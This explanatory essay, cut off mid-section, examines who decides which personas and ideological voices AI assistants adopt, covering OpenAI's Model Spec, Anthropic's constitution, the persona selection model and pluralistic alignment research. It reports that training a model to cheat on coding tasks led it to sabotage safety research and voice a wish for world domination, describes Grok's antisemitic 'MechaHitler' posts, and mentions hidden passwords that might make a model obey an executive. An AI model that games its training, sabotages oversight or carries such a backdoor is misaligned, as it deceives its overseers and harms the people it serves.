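# Who decides which personas and ideological voices an AI assistant may adopt

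## How an assistant takes on a character, and who sets the limits now

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most people encounter these assistants speaking in one even-tempered, helpful voice, but the same model can also speak as a pirate, a medieval bishop or a party spokesman. It can play a character for a few lines of a story, or for months as a companion with its own name.

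A persona is a character the model speaks as, with traits, values and a manner of speaking. An ideological voice is speech from a political, religious or moral outlook, whether the model performs that outlook or presents it as its own. The companies that train the models currently make most of the decisions about which of these an assistant may adopt, but they leave some of the choice to their customers and users.

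The range of characters an assistant can play comes from its training text, not from anyone programming them in. Novels, sermons, manifestos and forum arguments all have speakers, and to predict the next line of a sermon well, a system has to learn how preachers talk, which texts they cite and what they would never concede. If the text so far reads like a sermon, the most likely continuation is more sermon. An instruction such as "you are a pirate" similarly makes the words of a pirate more likely.

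After this stage, a model has no settled character. The developer (here, the company that trains the model) then trains it further on conversations. People write examples of good replies, people or other models rate competing replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that a language model can continue any text, but that it has tuned its own models to play a single participant in a conversation, "the assistant".

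That participant is the default, the way the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything different. Under one theory, the persona selection model, this stage of training picks one character from the many a model could play. Training makes the assistant by far the most likely speaker, but the other characters remain, and a request in plain words is usually enough to bring one out.

### Four kinds of voice

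People arguing about what an assistant may say often conflate four kinds of speech, which differ in who chose the words and how the listener understands them.

An assistant speaks in its own voice when it is not playing a character or arguing a side on request. Someone who asks it whether immigration is good for the country will take the answer as the view of the assistant or its maker. If the answer is slanted, that person receives a slant they did not ask for.

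Fictional characters are different because a novelist who requests a speech by a nationalist colonel has asked for those words and knows they are the character's. But fiction does not make all content safe, because working instructions for a bomb are just as dangerous when a character recites them.

A user may also ask an assistant to argue one side of an issue without playing a character, as when a student asks for the best case for closing the border. Essays and speeches get passed around, so the text may reach people who didn't ask for it, and it may not reveal that a model wrote it on request.

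The final kind of persona is a lasting one that an operator sets. An operator is a business or person that uses a developer's model to build a product, such as a companion app, a bank's branded helper or a political party's campaign chatbot. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".) The user did not write the character and often cannot read the instructions behind it. OpenAI notes that users may not know such instructions exist, and that users' goals may differ from those of the instructions' author.

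The boundaries between the four are not firm. A role-play that a user continues every evening for a year becomes something close to a companion, and a one-sided essay shown without its prompt looks just like the assistant's own opinion.

### The layers of decision

Four layers of decisions shape an assistant's reply. The first is training. The second is the model specification, a developer's written account of how its models should behave, which has much of its effect through training. The third is the operator's instructions, usually a block of text the model receives before the conversation starts. The fourth is the user's request.

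In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company calls the Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. The core of that framework is a "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority. The levels in the 2025 edition were these:

| Level | Who writes it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
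| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or messages to the model | Root rules; some defaults yield to OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer (the operator) | The operator, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; the defaults also yield to the operator's explicit instructions |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; the defaults also yield to an explicit request from the user |
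| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Any of the above, and even a hint from context |

When two messages have the same level of authority, the later one overrides the earlier one. Quoted text, web pages and files have no authority unless someone with authority grants it to them.

The last two rows matter most for personas because they separate defaults that a hint can override from defaults that only an explicit request can override. In OpenAI's example of a hint, a user asks for a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user hasn't mentioned it.

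### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types, "Answer as a hard-line nationalist: should the country take in more refugees?" It is unclear which of the four voices the user wants. It could be a character or a one-sided argument with a label, and the model has to guess from the rest of the conversation.

Training determines much of how an assistant will play a character before a user asks for one. The training data contains enough nationalist oratory for the model to imitate it fluently, and later training makes some sentences unlikely whatever character it plays.

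OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and operators can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. A political slant therefore needs a request, although a hint is enough for the pirate to swear. This user has asked, so the model may speak as the nationalist. A second user, whose old chats suggest nationalist sympathies but who simply asks about refugees, should get the objective answer.

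The request does not override the rules above it. In all uses of its models, OpenAI rules out help with violence, terrorism and persecution, as well as "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found these red lines unchanged. So an assistant playing the nationalist may argue heatedly for closed borders but may not help plan an attack on a refugee hostel. A campaign's request for ten thousand such speeches, each tailored to a particular voter's fears, would presumably violate the ban on manipulation.

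Abuse of refugees as a group falls somewhere between heated speech and an attack. OpenAI's 2025 rules let the model discuss hateful ideas for information, but barred it from generating hateful content aimed at protected groups, such as racial or religious groups. A nationalist character can move from one to the other in the next sentence, so the model has to judge where discussion ends and hateful content begins.

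The operator can restrict which characters users may request, or set one permanently. A school that runs a history tutor may tell the model not to play characters, and that instruction overrides a pupil's request. A debate-training app may make the nationalist a permanent opponent, so that no pupil has to ask for it. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude here, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market.

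OpenAI can act as the operator in ChatGPT itself, but it has set itself some limits. In its consumer products, customisation and localisation should never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. A ChatGPT adapted to the tastes of a nationalist country might use the local idiom, but it should not drop its objective default to suit them. The exception could apply if the country passed a law requiring the change.

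The user's instructions also have limits, mostly on how long they last. If the user writes "now drop the act", that message overrides the earlier request. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that under the new section on context and memory, the model should not store a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should therefore return to its default when the user asks a question about refugees the following week. It should also answer fully and accurately if the user asks how earlier chats shaped a reply. If the user pastes in a manifesto that ends "speak like this from now on", that line does not count as an instruction by itself.

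### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI updated the text between the 2025 and October versions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an 18 August update that, among other things, clarified the principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens", which bears on companion-like personas. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the larger October revision, which reorganised the text around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

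OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its rulebook. Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer, while stronger defaults such as objectivity stay. Mowshowitz found that two whole user-level sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", had been removed, along with the mention of kindness, and objected that loving humanity is not a style. Those passages described the default character, so OpenAI now specifies less about who the model is when nobody has asked it to adopt a persona. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports for the news site The Next Web that the text also now says "GPT" where it used to say "the assistant".

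One addition is a default that the model should follow relevant social norms. Another concerns people's own choices. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out what a user could regret, but it should not treat its prediction that the user will have second thoughts as the user's decision. In the nationalist example, this seems to let the model add a word of caution alongside the speech, but not quietly make the character milder than the user requested.

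Much of the older approach to controversy dates from February 2025, when OpenAI wrote intellectual freedom into the Spec. People should be able to explore, debate and create "no matter how challenging or controversial a topic may be", within limits such as the ban on detailed bomb-making instructions. Under that year's honesty rules, the model should also usually comply if a user asked it to play a role or even to lie. Mowshowitz judges the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally the same.

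All of this describes intended behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. They call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps refining its systems, and a living document that changes in response to feedback and new cases.

The suite dates from March 2026, so Guo and Wolfe wrote it for an earlier edition of the Spec. Because the Spec is so long, a model could also score well overall and still often break the rules on politics or role-play. When OpenAI released the October edition, it repeated that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

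### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution. By the company's account, the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* has a crucial role in training and is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for the model. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude. It covers the mainline, general-access models, but the company also has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

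Anthropic's layers resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it within what the operator allows. An operator may give Claude a different name and personality, but may not use the persona to remove Claude's underlying principles or have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, who chooses parts with some ethical care and whose own values stay the same from one part to the next.

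By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer an opinion. If asked for its view, it may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence on a factual matter is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. Operators can change these defaults within the outer bounds.

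Claude can argue a side even when it is reticent about its own views. Anthropic wants it to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who do hold them would recognise. Under the constitution, a persuasive essay or a role-play that the user has set up is not a lie, because neither is a sincere assertion. So Claude would probably argue the nationalist's case as well, and a caricature would not meet the constitution's standard.

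The two documents differ most in form on hateful content. Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, covers such things as help with mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children, but not hateful speech. Claude has to weigh hateful speech, like most things, against the purpose and setting of the request. This fits the broader contrast Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened with the October edition.

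### Other developers, and what stays unpublished

Until recently few other companies published anything comparable, but that is changing. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Some companies publish system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. xAI began releasing those for its assistant Grok in May 2025. System prompts show what a company tells the finished model, but much less about the character it trained the model to have.

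Even the fullest rulebooks are incomplete. OpenAI states that its public Spec may not include every detail, though it says the text is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave. It also promises further transparency about significant changes to a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, such as those made through system messages or because of local law. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require it, so a person talking to a branded persona may have no way to find out who wrote the character or what its instructions are.

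## The view that developers should decide

The companies that train AI models already make most of the decisions about their assistants' characters. The simplest reason to leave those decisions with them is that they are responsible for the models, which they train, sell access to and have to repair when something goes wrong. Anthropic has a further reason, which Frazier (2026) quotes in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*. The company thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, as "a calculated bet", because if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier". A company that believed this would defeat much of the purpose of the bet if it let someone else decide its model's character.

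A developer also cannot easily decline to choose, because if training gives an assistant a character, someone has to pick it. *The Best AI Has a Personality* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the GUARD Act, a proposed US law that would keep minors away from AI companions. Under the bill, one mark of a companion is a "persistent identity, persona, or character" that presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The foundation objects that nearly every assistant has a lasting character, because successful training produces one.

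### The persona selection model

The technical basis for treating character as a safety matter is a theory that three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, named and defended in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They do not claim to have originated the idea, which others had discussed for years.

The theory starts from the range of characters that a model learns to imitate by learning to predict text. Imitating them requires more than copying how they speak. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

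The developer then formats text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. The user's question is one turn, and the model writes the next turn as the Assistant would probably reply. At this stage the Assistant is only a role the model plays, though it already works as a crude helper.

Developers then train the model on preferred answers. According to the theory, this refines the Assistant roughly within the range of characters the model could already simulate. Each training example also acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, so the model shifts towards the sort of character who would give that reply.

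An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. If the model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 10% that it is a malicious one, a single example can reverse the balance. When asked for ordinary code, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one example containing a hole, the probability of malice rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would be equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at 10%. Real training changes a model much less per example and doesn't explicitly calculate these probabilities, but Marks and colleagues describe a shift in the same direction.

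Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These effects disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

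An outsider who writes a sensible-looking rule may not foresee how training an assistant to follow it might affect the rest of the assistant's character. For example, a rule might require an assistant to keep its operator's instructions confidential. A developer could train the assistant to pretend it doesn't know the instructions, or to say that it can't share them. Both responses keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues expect the first to make the assistant more willing to lie. The developer can train the assistant both ways and compare the results. Outsiders usually can't, though researchers outside the big companies have found some of these side effects themselves.

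Marks and colleagues cite some support for the theory from work that found a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to being the Assistant. That direction existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters. But they are unsure how complete the theory is. A model might have goals that belong to no character, and longer assistant training, which developers scaled up during 2025, might make future models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues also attribute many unhuman mistakes to the model simulating a human-like character badly, which makes the theory hard to refute.

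Even a complete theory would show only that character affects safety and that whoever chooses a character needs the developer's help to test it. This wouldn't establish that the developer should make the choice, because an outside body could choose the character and leave the training to the company.

### Character instead of rules

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution but is not speaking for Anthropic here, distinguishes two ways of using such a document. A developer can build a model that keeps checking what the document requires, or one that has absorbed its values and acts on them directly. Most people whose parents raised them to be honest are like the second, because they tell the truth without first considering what their parents would say.

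Carlsmith's worry about the first kind follows from the persona selection model. If models draw on human characters, he thinks it is dangerous to select the character of someone who does whatever a text orders, even after it has been rewritten to order murder. He also thinks that models already understand ordinary morality well, and that forcing them to follow someone's attempt to reduce it to rules can make them behave worse. Still, he considers the choice between the two kinds open and partly empirical, and he accepts that strict rules make a model easier to predict.

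That loss of predictability also affects who holds power. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the more a company relies on broad virtues, the more authority passes to the people inside it who define those virtues and decide the exceptions. Users can point to a broken rule much more easily than they can show that a model was not wise enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a well-made persona can make an AI model safer for children. Its reasoning is that an outside filter can't anticipate every turn a conversation might take, so the model itself must exercise judgement, and the persona maintains that judgement. Its example is Khanmigo, a tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, whose Socratic character asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers. The foundation gives no figures on how pupils did. It also concedes that personas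 weaken during long conversations, and that this happened in several of the best-known chatbot disasters.

### An editorial choice

Choosing an AI assistant's character, tone and values resembles an editor's work. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to regulate speech, protects at least the parts of AI constitutions that express values. They count OpenAI's Model Spec as a constitution too.

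American courts presume that laws aimed at the content of fully expressive speech are unconstitutional, but they give the government more freedom to regulate advertising and let it regulate instruction manuals with little difficulty. McMullan and Frazier place AI constitutions somewhere in between. Any seller would want a model to be careful with medical advice, so a government could probably require that. But they see differences over honesty as an expression of each company's values. They read OpenAI's document as permitting some white lies and Anthropic's as forbidding almost all of them.

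First Amendment protection depends largely on whether a court can find a human speaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that handing decisions to machine-learning systems may weaken the connection to the human choices that the Amendment protects. A company expresses very little by telling a system to maximise engagement, but an AI constitution has identifiable authors and appears under the company's name. McMullan and Frazier think that if Congress ordered every AI constitution to forbid "wokeness", the law would face the same problem as a Florida law that made newspapers print candidates' replies to critical articles. The Supreme Court struck down the Florida law in 1974.

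None of these precedents concerned an AI constitution, and a court might treat the document as machine instructions written in English and give it weaker protection. McMullan and Frazier also say the government could still require companies to publish their constitutions, refuse to buy models whose constitutions it dislikes, and regulate what AI agents do. The right they defend applies only against the state, so it might stop a government from rewriting Claude's character, but it would not help a user who objects to the character Anthropic chose.

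### Many published constitutions

Carlsmith wants developers to publish the constitution of any model in significant use, inside or outside the company, and to publish changes soon after making them. His case for letting developers decide doesn't rest on their having good judgement. Publication would let people tell whether a behaviour they disliked was a fault or a decision, and it would also restrain the company a little. For example, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help even Anthropic abuse its power. If the company replaced that with an order to obey its chief executive, the public would see the change and could protest.

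He also wants constitutions to differ between companies. Users could compare them and leave a company whose choices they disliked. Researchers would learn more from several approaches than from one, and models with different characters would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

Goldstein and Salib, in *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, go further and propose that each company make many AIs with many sets of values. They argue that this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, create value that no single AI would produce and keep one set of values from becoming permanent. As McMullan and Frazier describe the proposal, the AIs would share a core that might require them to obey the law, be honest, accept correction and avoid causing mass destruction. A user could then switch to a different AI from the same company, although the company would presumably still decide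 which ones to offer.

### The charge of unaccountable power

In *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?*, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) sees Claude's constitution as part of "a striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to private technology firms.

The philosopher Seth Lazar explains why letting developers decide might be wrong even if they choose well. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that alignment, the work of fitting a model to human values, really governs users by taking options away from them, though companies usually describe it as a way of governing the model. People can break a law against some kind of speech, and can do so openly as a protest. But someone who asks for a character that the developer has trained the model to refuse doesn't get it, even if nobody outside the company knows the rule exists.

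Lazar thinks anyone who governs others has to justify what they use their power for, how they use it and why they have a right to it. A good answer to the first question doesn't settle the other two, and companies that advertise how well they have aligned their models are at best answering the first. He gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about content. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook alone decided to create it, so Lazar concludes that it lacks the authority to govern. He thinks that authority has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes him as saying that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority."

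Lazar wrote before the long constitution of 2026, and his complaint about secrecy now applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI. His question about authority still stands. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that publishing a document doesn't make the people who wrote it accountable to the people it governs. Claude operates in dozens of countries on values that a team in San Francisco chose. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (Mowshowitz) notes that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve amendments. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that very few people write the document and that the process is fairly informal.

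A newspaper also chooses its voice without asking its readers, and few people would call that governing them. Lazar allows for such cases, saying that the questions of how and by whom are easy to answer when someone acts within a domain that is properly theirs. The disagreement therefore depends on whether designing an assistant's character is more like editing a newspaper or making the rules for a public place. The newspaper seems the better comparison for an assistant with few users and many rivals, but a weaker one for ChatGPT, which has a billion weekly users by McMullan and Frazier's figure.

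### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on Musk's social network, X. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt over the 4 July weekend in 2025 to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

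xAI removed the line that day. In the evening it announced that it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted. According to KnowTechie, it also disabled Grok for a time.

xAI apologised late on Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In the statement, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that ran before Grok itself, not the underlying language model. It said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that it had since removed the code and reworked the system. The Decoder describes the fault as an outdated instruction in the system prompt that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

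These accounts don't fully match. The line about political incorrectness was added over the weekend, but the fault that xAI blamed lasted only 16 hours. Both seem to have been active on the Tuesday, so it is hard for anyone outside xAI to tell how much each contributed. Under the persona selection model, they could have combined because an instruction to be politically incorrect and a feed of extremist posts both fit the same type of speaker, though this is a guess about this case.

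The episode partly supports the argument from responsibility, because only xAI could find and remove the fault. But xAI had also made the change that preceded the posts, without needing anyone else's agreement.

### Publication, competition and exit

Defenders of the developers can reply that this power has limits because companies publish their rules and compete for users, who can leave. Publication did help with Grok. The new instruction was publicly available (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), so reporters could quote it within days. But publishing the instruction didn't prevent the posts, and the public learned about the faulty code from xAI's own apology.

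Constitutions have similar gaps. Carlsmith concedes that Claude's constitution leaves the model's behaviour open in many situations and that much of the training remains private. A reader could not tell from the text whether a hidden password would make the model obey an executive. Abiri also cites Anthropic's admission that it would not necessarily use the same constitution to train the models it supplies to the US military.

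Competition can also lead companies to make bad decisions. Klaassen and Schroeder point to Anthropic's overhaul of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company retreated from a commitment to stop developing dangerous models even if that meant falling behind its rivals. Users may reward the wrong character too. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a model trained only on people's ratings becomes too eager to please.

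How easily people can switch assistants depends on who they are. Someone who chats with an assistant at home can open another one in a minute, although Carlsmith counts only three or four leading companies and doubts that such an expensive industry can support many more. A patient or a pupil usually has to use whatever the hospital or school has bought. The institution may be stuck too. Klaassen and Schroeder ask what recourse it has if it builds its work around a model and the developer then changes it. Abiri reports that after the US government banned Claude across its agencies in early 2026, the military kept using it to process targets because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

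Switching to a different assistant also does little for people who never used the first one. A Jewish user of X who had never spoken to Grok could still see its praise of Hitler in a reply to someone else.

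## The view that users and communities should choose among many voices

Someone who likes ChatGPT but dislikes how it talks about religion can switch to a rival only by giving up the whole product. A more direct remedy is to let people keep the assistant and choose its voice. Adults are already free to read, write and argue from almost any outlook. Librarians lend Marx and Hayek to anyone who asks, without saying which is right, and people who hold this view want an assistant to offer different voices on the same terms.

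Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, set out the argument from user autonomy. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, yet developers have typically tuned them on feedback from fewer than a hundred people, who follow guidelines that a few researchers wrote. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They think people who control how a model behaves may come to see the technology as their own. They also borrow the argument from social media debates that, except for the most harmful and illegal material, users should decide what they see, even if others would find it offensive.

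AI models have refused to voice some political outlooks more than others, which weakens a company's claim that it stays out of politics by declining to voice contested ones. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions various models would argue for. Most would not, or could not, argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for socially liberal, economically right-wing ones. Yet most would argue for views further left and more liberal than their own default. A student who wanted the libertarian case against a minimum wage could therefore get less help than one who wanted the radical case for raising it. Newer models may be less restrictive, since the range that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew from version 2 to version 4. A refusal can be a political stance and still be justified. Many people would defend a company that refused to write propaganda for a dictatorship,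 but the company would have to defend the refusal as a judgement, not as abstention.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralism means making room for several reasonable but conflicting outlooks instead of choosing one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could do this.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If a user asked whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, the model would give the case for telling her, for staying out of it and for confronting the husband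 first.

Steerable pluralism means that the model takes on an outlook when someone asks for it and gives answers that follow from that outlook. A user could ask what a Catholic priest or a strict utilitarian would advise about the affair. This form is the closest to adopting a persona.

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer to a question about as often as people in a chosen population do. If 70% of Japanese adults agree with a statement, the model should agree with it in about 70% of new conversations. Researchers want this so they can simulate a population or try out a survey before paying to run it with real people.

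The refugee question shows how far apart the three are. Suppose that 50% of a country's adults want fewer refugees, 30% want the same number and 20% want more. (These figures are invented.)

| Form | What the user asks | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Should the country take in more refugees?" | One reply that gives all three positions and the reasons for each |
| Steerable | The same question, with "Answer as a hard-line nationalist" | One reply that argues for fewer refugees, on grounds a nationalist would accept |
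| Distributional | The same question, in 100 separate conversations | About 50 replies for fewer, 30 for the same number and 20 for more |

The distributional model is balanced only across the hundred conversations. Each user sees a single reply, and the assistant tells half of them that the country should take in fewer refugees. This makes the model a poor design for an assistant's own voice, though it may be useful to pollsters. The other two forms are easier to combine, since an assistant could lay out the range of views by default and take a side on request. OpenAI's current rules come fairly close to this because they set an objective default and allow for explicit requests.

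A model can match overall public opinion exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still produce the correct overall figure of 50%.

### What later research added

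The 2024 roadmap included evidence that training a model to be an assistant narrows the range of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers to survey questions and those of real people, with zero meaning that the two spreads of opinion were identical. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, the distance from the American public rose from 0.37 before assistant training to 0.53 after it.

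*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more benign explanation for at least some of the narrowing. In open-ended questions, trained models drop irrelevant text and combine several of the untrained model's answers into one longer reply. On the refugee question, a hundred one-sided replies would become a hundred replies that each cover several sides. This can't easily explain the survey results, because a model that has to pick one option can't combine several.

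Assistant training also seems to make models harder to steer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a task and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and tested how well they predicted the next answer. Across 76 comparisons, the usual training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in only 7. They suggest that this may be because training gives a model strong tendencies that are hard to override with examples in the prompt, which fits the theory that training makes the Assistant by far the most likely speaker. They then trained models on tasks with many valid answers, drawn from more than 40 sources. These models were usually as steerable as models without the usual training, and sometimes more so. All the models tested were fairly small, so the largest commercial assistants may behave differently.

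In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure the Overton form. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions on subjects such as free speech, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well replies from eight models represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The team used these votes to group participants by viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

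On gun control, for example, this method found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same reply would score 0.66 if each view were weighted by the number of people who held it. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score, where 1.0 is perfect. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69. These models are now old, and a score near 1.0 may be unrealistic because people can feel that a reply has shortchanged a view it does mention. On the 15 questions that allowed a comparison, the models with wider coverage also tended to strike people as more politically slanted, so an assistant that both parties approve of equally may still not cover what either of them thinks.

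Little of this work has been tested for the specific communities it is supposed to serve. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found none that tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or social group. A developer who wanted to know whether its assistant covers the range of opinion among Indonesians or American Muslims would have little existing research to build on.

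### Who draws the bounds

Few people who favour choice think it should be unlimited. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which no lower tier may permit what a higher one forbids. The top tier bars anyone from personalising a model to produce illegal material, such as incitement to genocide and child abuse. In the second, each organisation sets its own limits, so one company might allow "anti-woke" jokes and far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist positions. In the third, users choose within whatever remains, which would at least include matters such as style and reading level.

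Kirk and colleagues connect limits on personalisation to older arguments about liberty, such as John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Mill might have let people personalise their assistants as long as nobody else was harmed. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a man who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments and then posts them on forums. His autonomy is a good reason to let him read what he likes in private, but a much weaker reason to help him post those comments where women will read them.

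The scheme's weakness is that it leaves companies to decide on nearly every disputed persona, because these fall in the middle tier. The law in most democracies doesn't forbid a chatbot that talks like a far-right columnist, and letting users pick a reading level is uncontroversial. Users gain something only if companies set different limits.

Kirk and colleagues also distinguish a model that adapts to one person from a ready-made model that a person picks because it suits their community. They compare the first to a bespoke suit and the second to one off the peg. The adaptive model fits better, but it needs personal data and may guess a user's values from where they live or who they resemble, whereas someone who picks a model from a list at least chooses knowingly.

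A list of this kind could contain several defaults for different value systems. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) welcomes developers' published rulebooks but objects that they give every user the same values whatever their culture. Changing the language doesn't solve this. The paper cites a study that compared four models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. The models' answers leaned towards Western views even when the researchers wrote to them in the local language. With several defaults, a Catholic school could choose one whose advice on marriage starts from church teaching, and the school next door could choose a secular one. Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a thousand constitutions takes the same idea much further.

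But a user may disagree with the community's choice. A pupil at the Catholic school who has stopped believing still gets the Catholic default. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about countries, where a model can reproduce the dominant norm and miss how many people disagree with it. The argument from autonomy therefore supports letting a community set the starting point, but using it to defend a setting that members can't change is much harder.

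### Several personas at once

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also proposes a design that doesn't require anyone to settle on one voice. In its mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question side by side, and the user can change how many voices there are and how much they differ. One model would typically produce all four. The argument is that readers have to compare competing answers, whereas a single polished answer leaves them little to do.

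Some evidence suggests that people think harder when a chatbot withholds a finished answer. The paper describes a study of 94 university students in which those who used a chatbot that asked Socratic questions got higher marks on their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. But that chatbot had only one voice, so the result doesn't show that four would help. The paper acknowledges that researchers have rarely tested interfaces with several voices on real users.

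The four characters in the mock-up also differ mostly in temperament. If a user asked about refugees, the Optimist and the Skeptic could easily share the underlying model's political assumptions while appearing to debate. A panel of a nationalist, a liberal and a socialist would be more useful here, if the model could play them accurately.

### Caricature

There is good reason to doubt that it could. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer as real respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They gave the models each person's demographic details, such as age, sex and education, and for the American respondents, political views as well.

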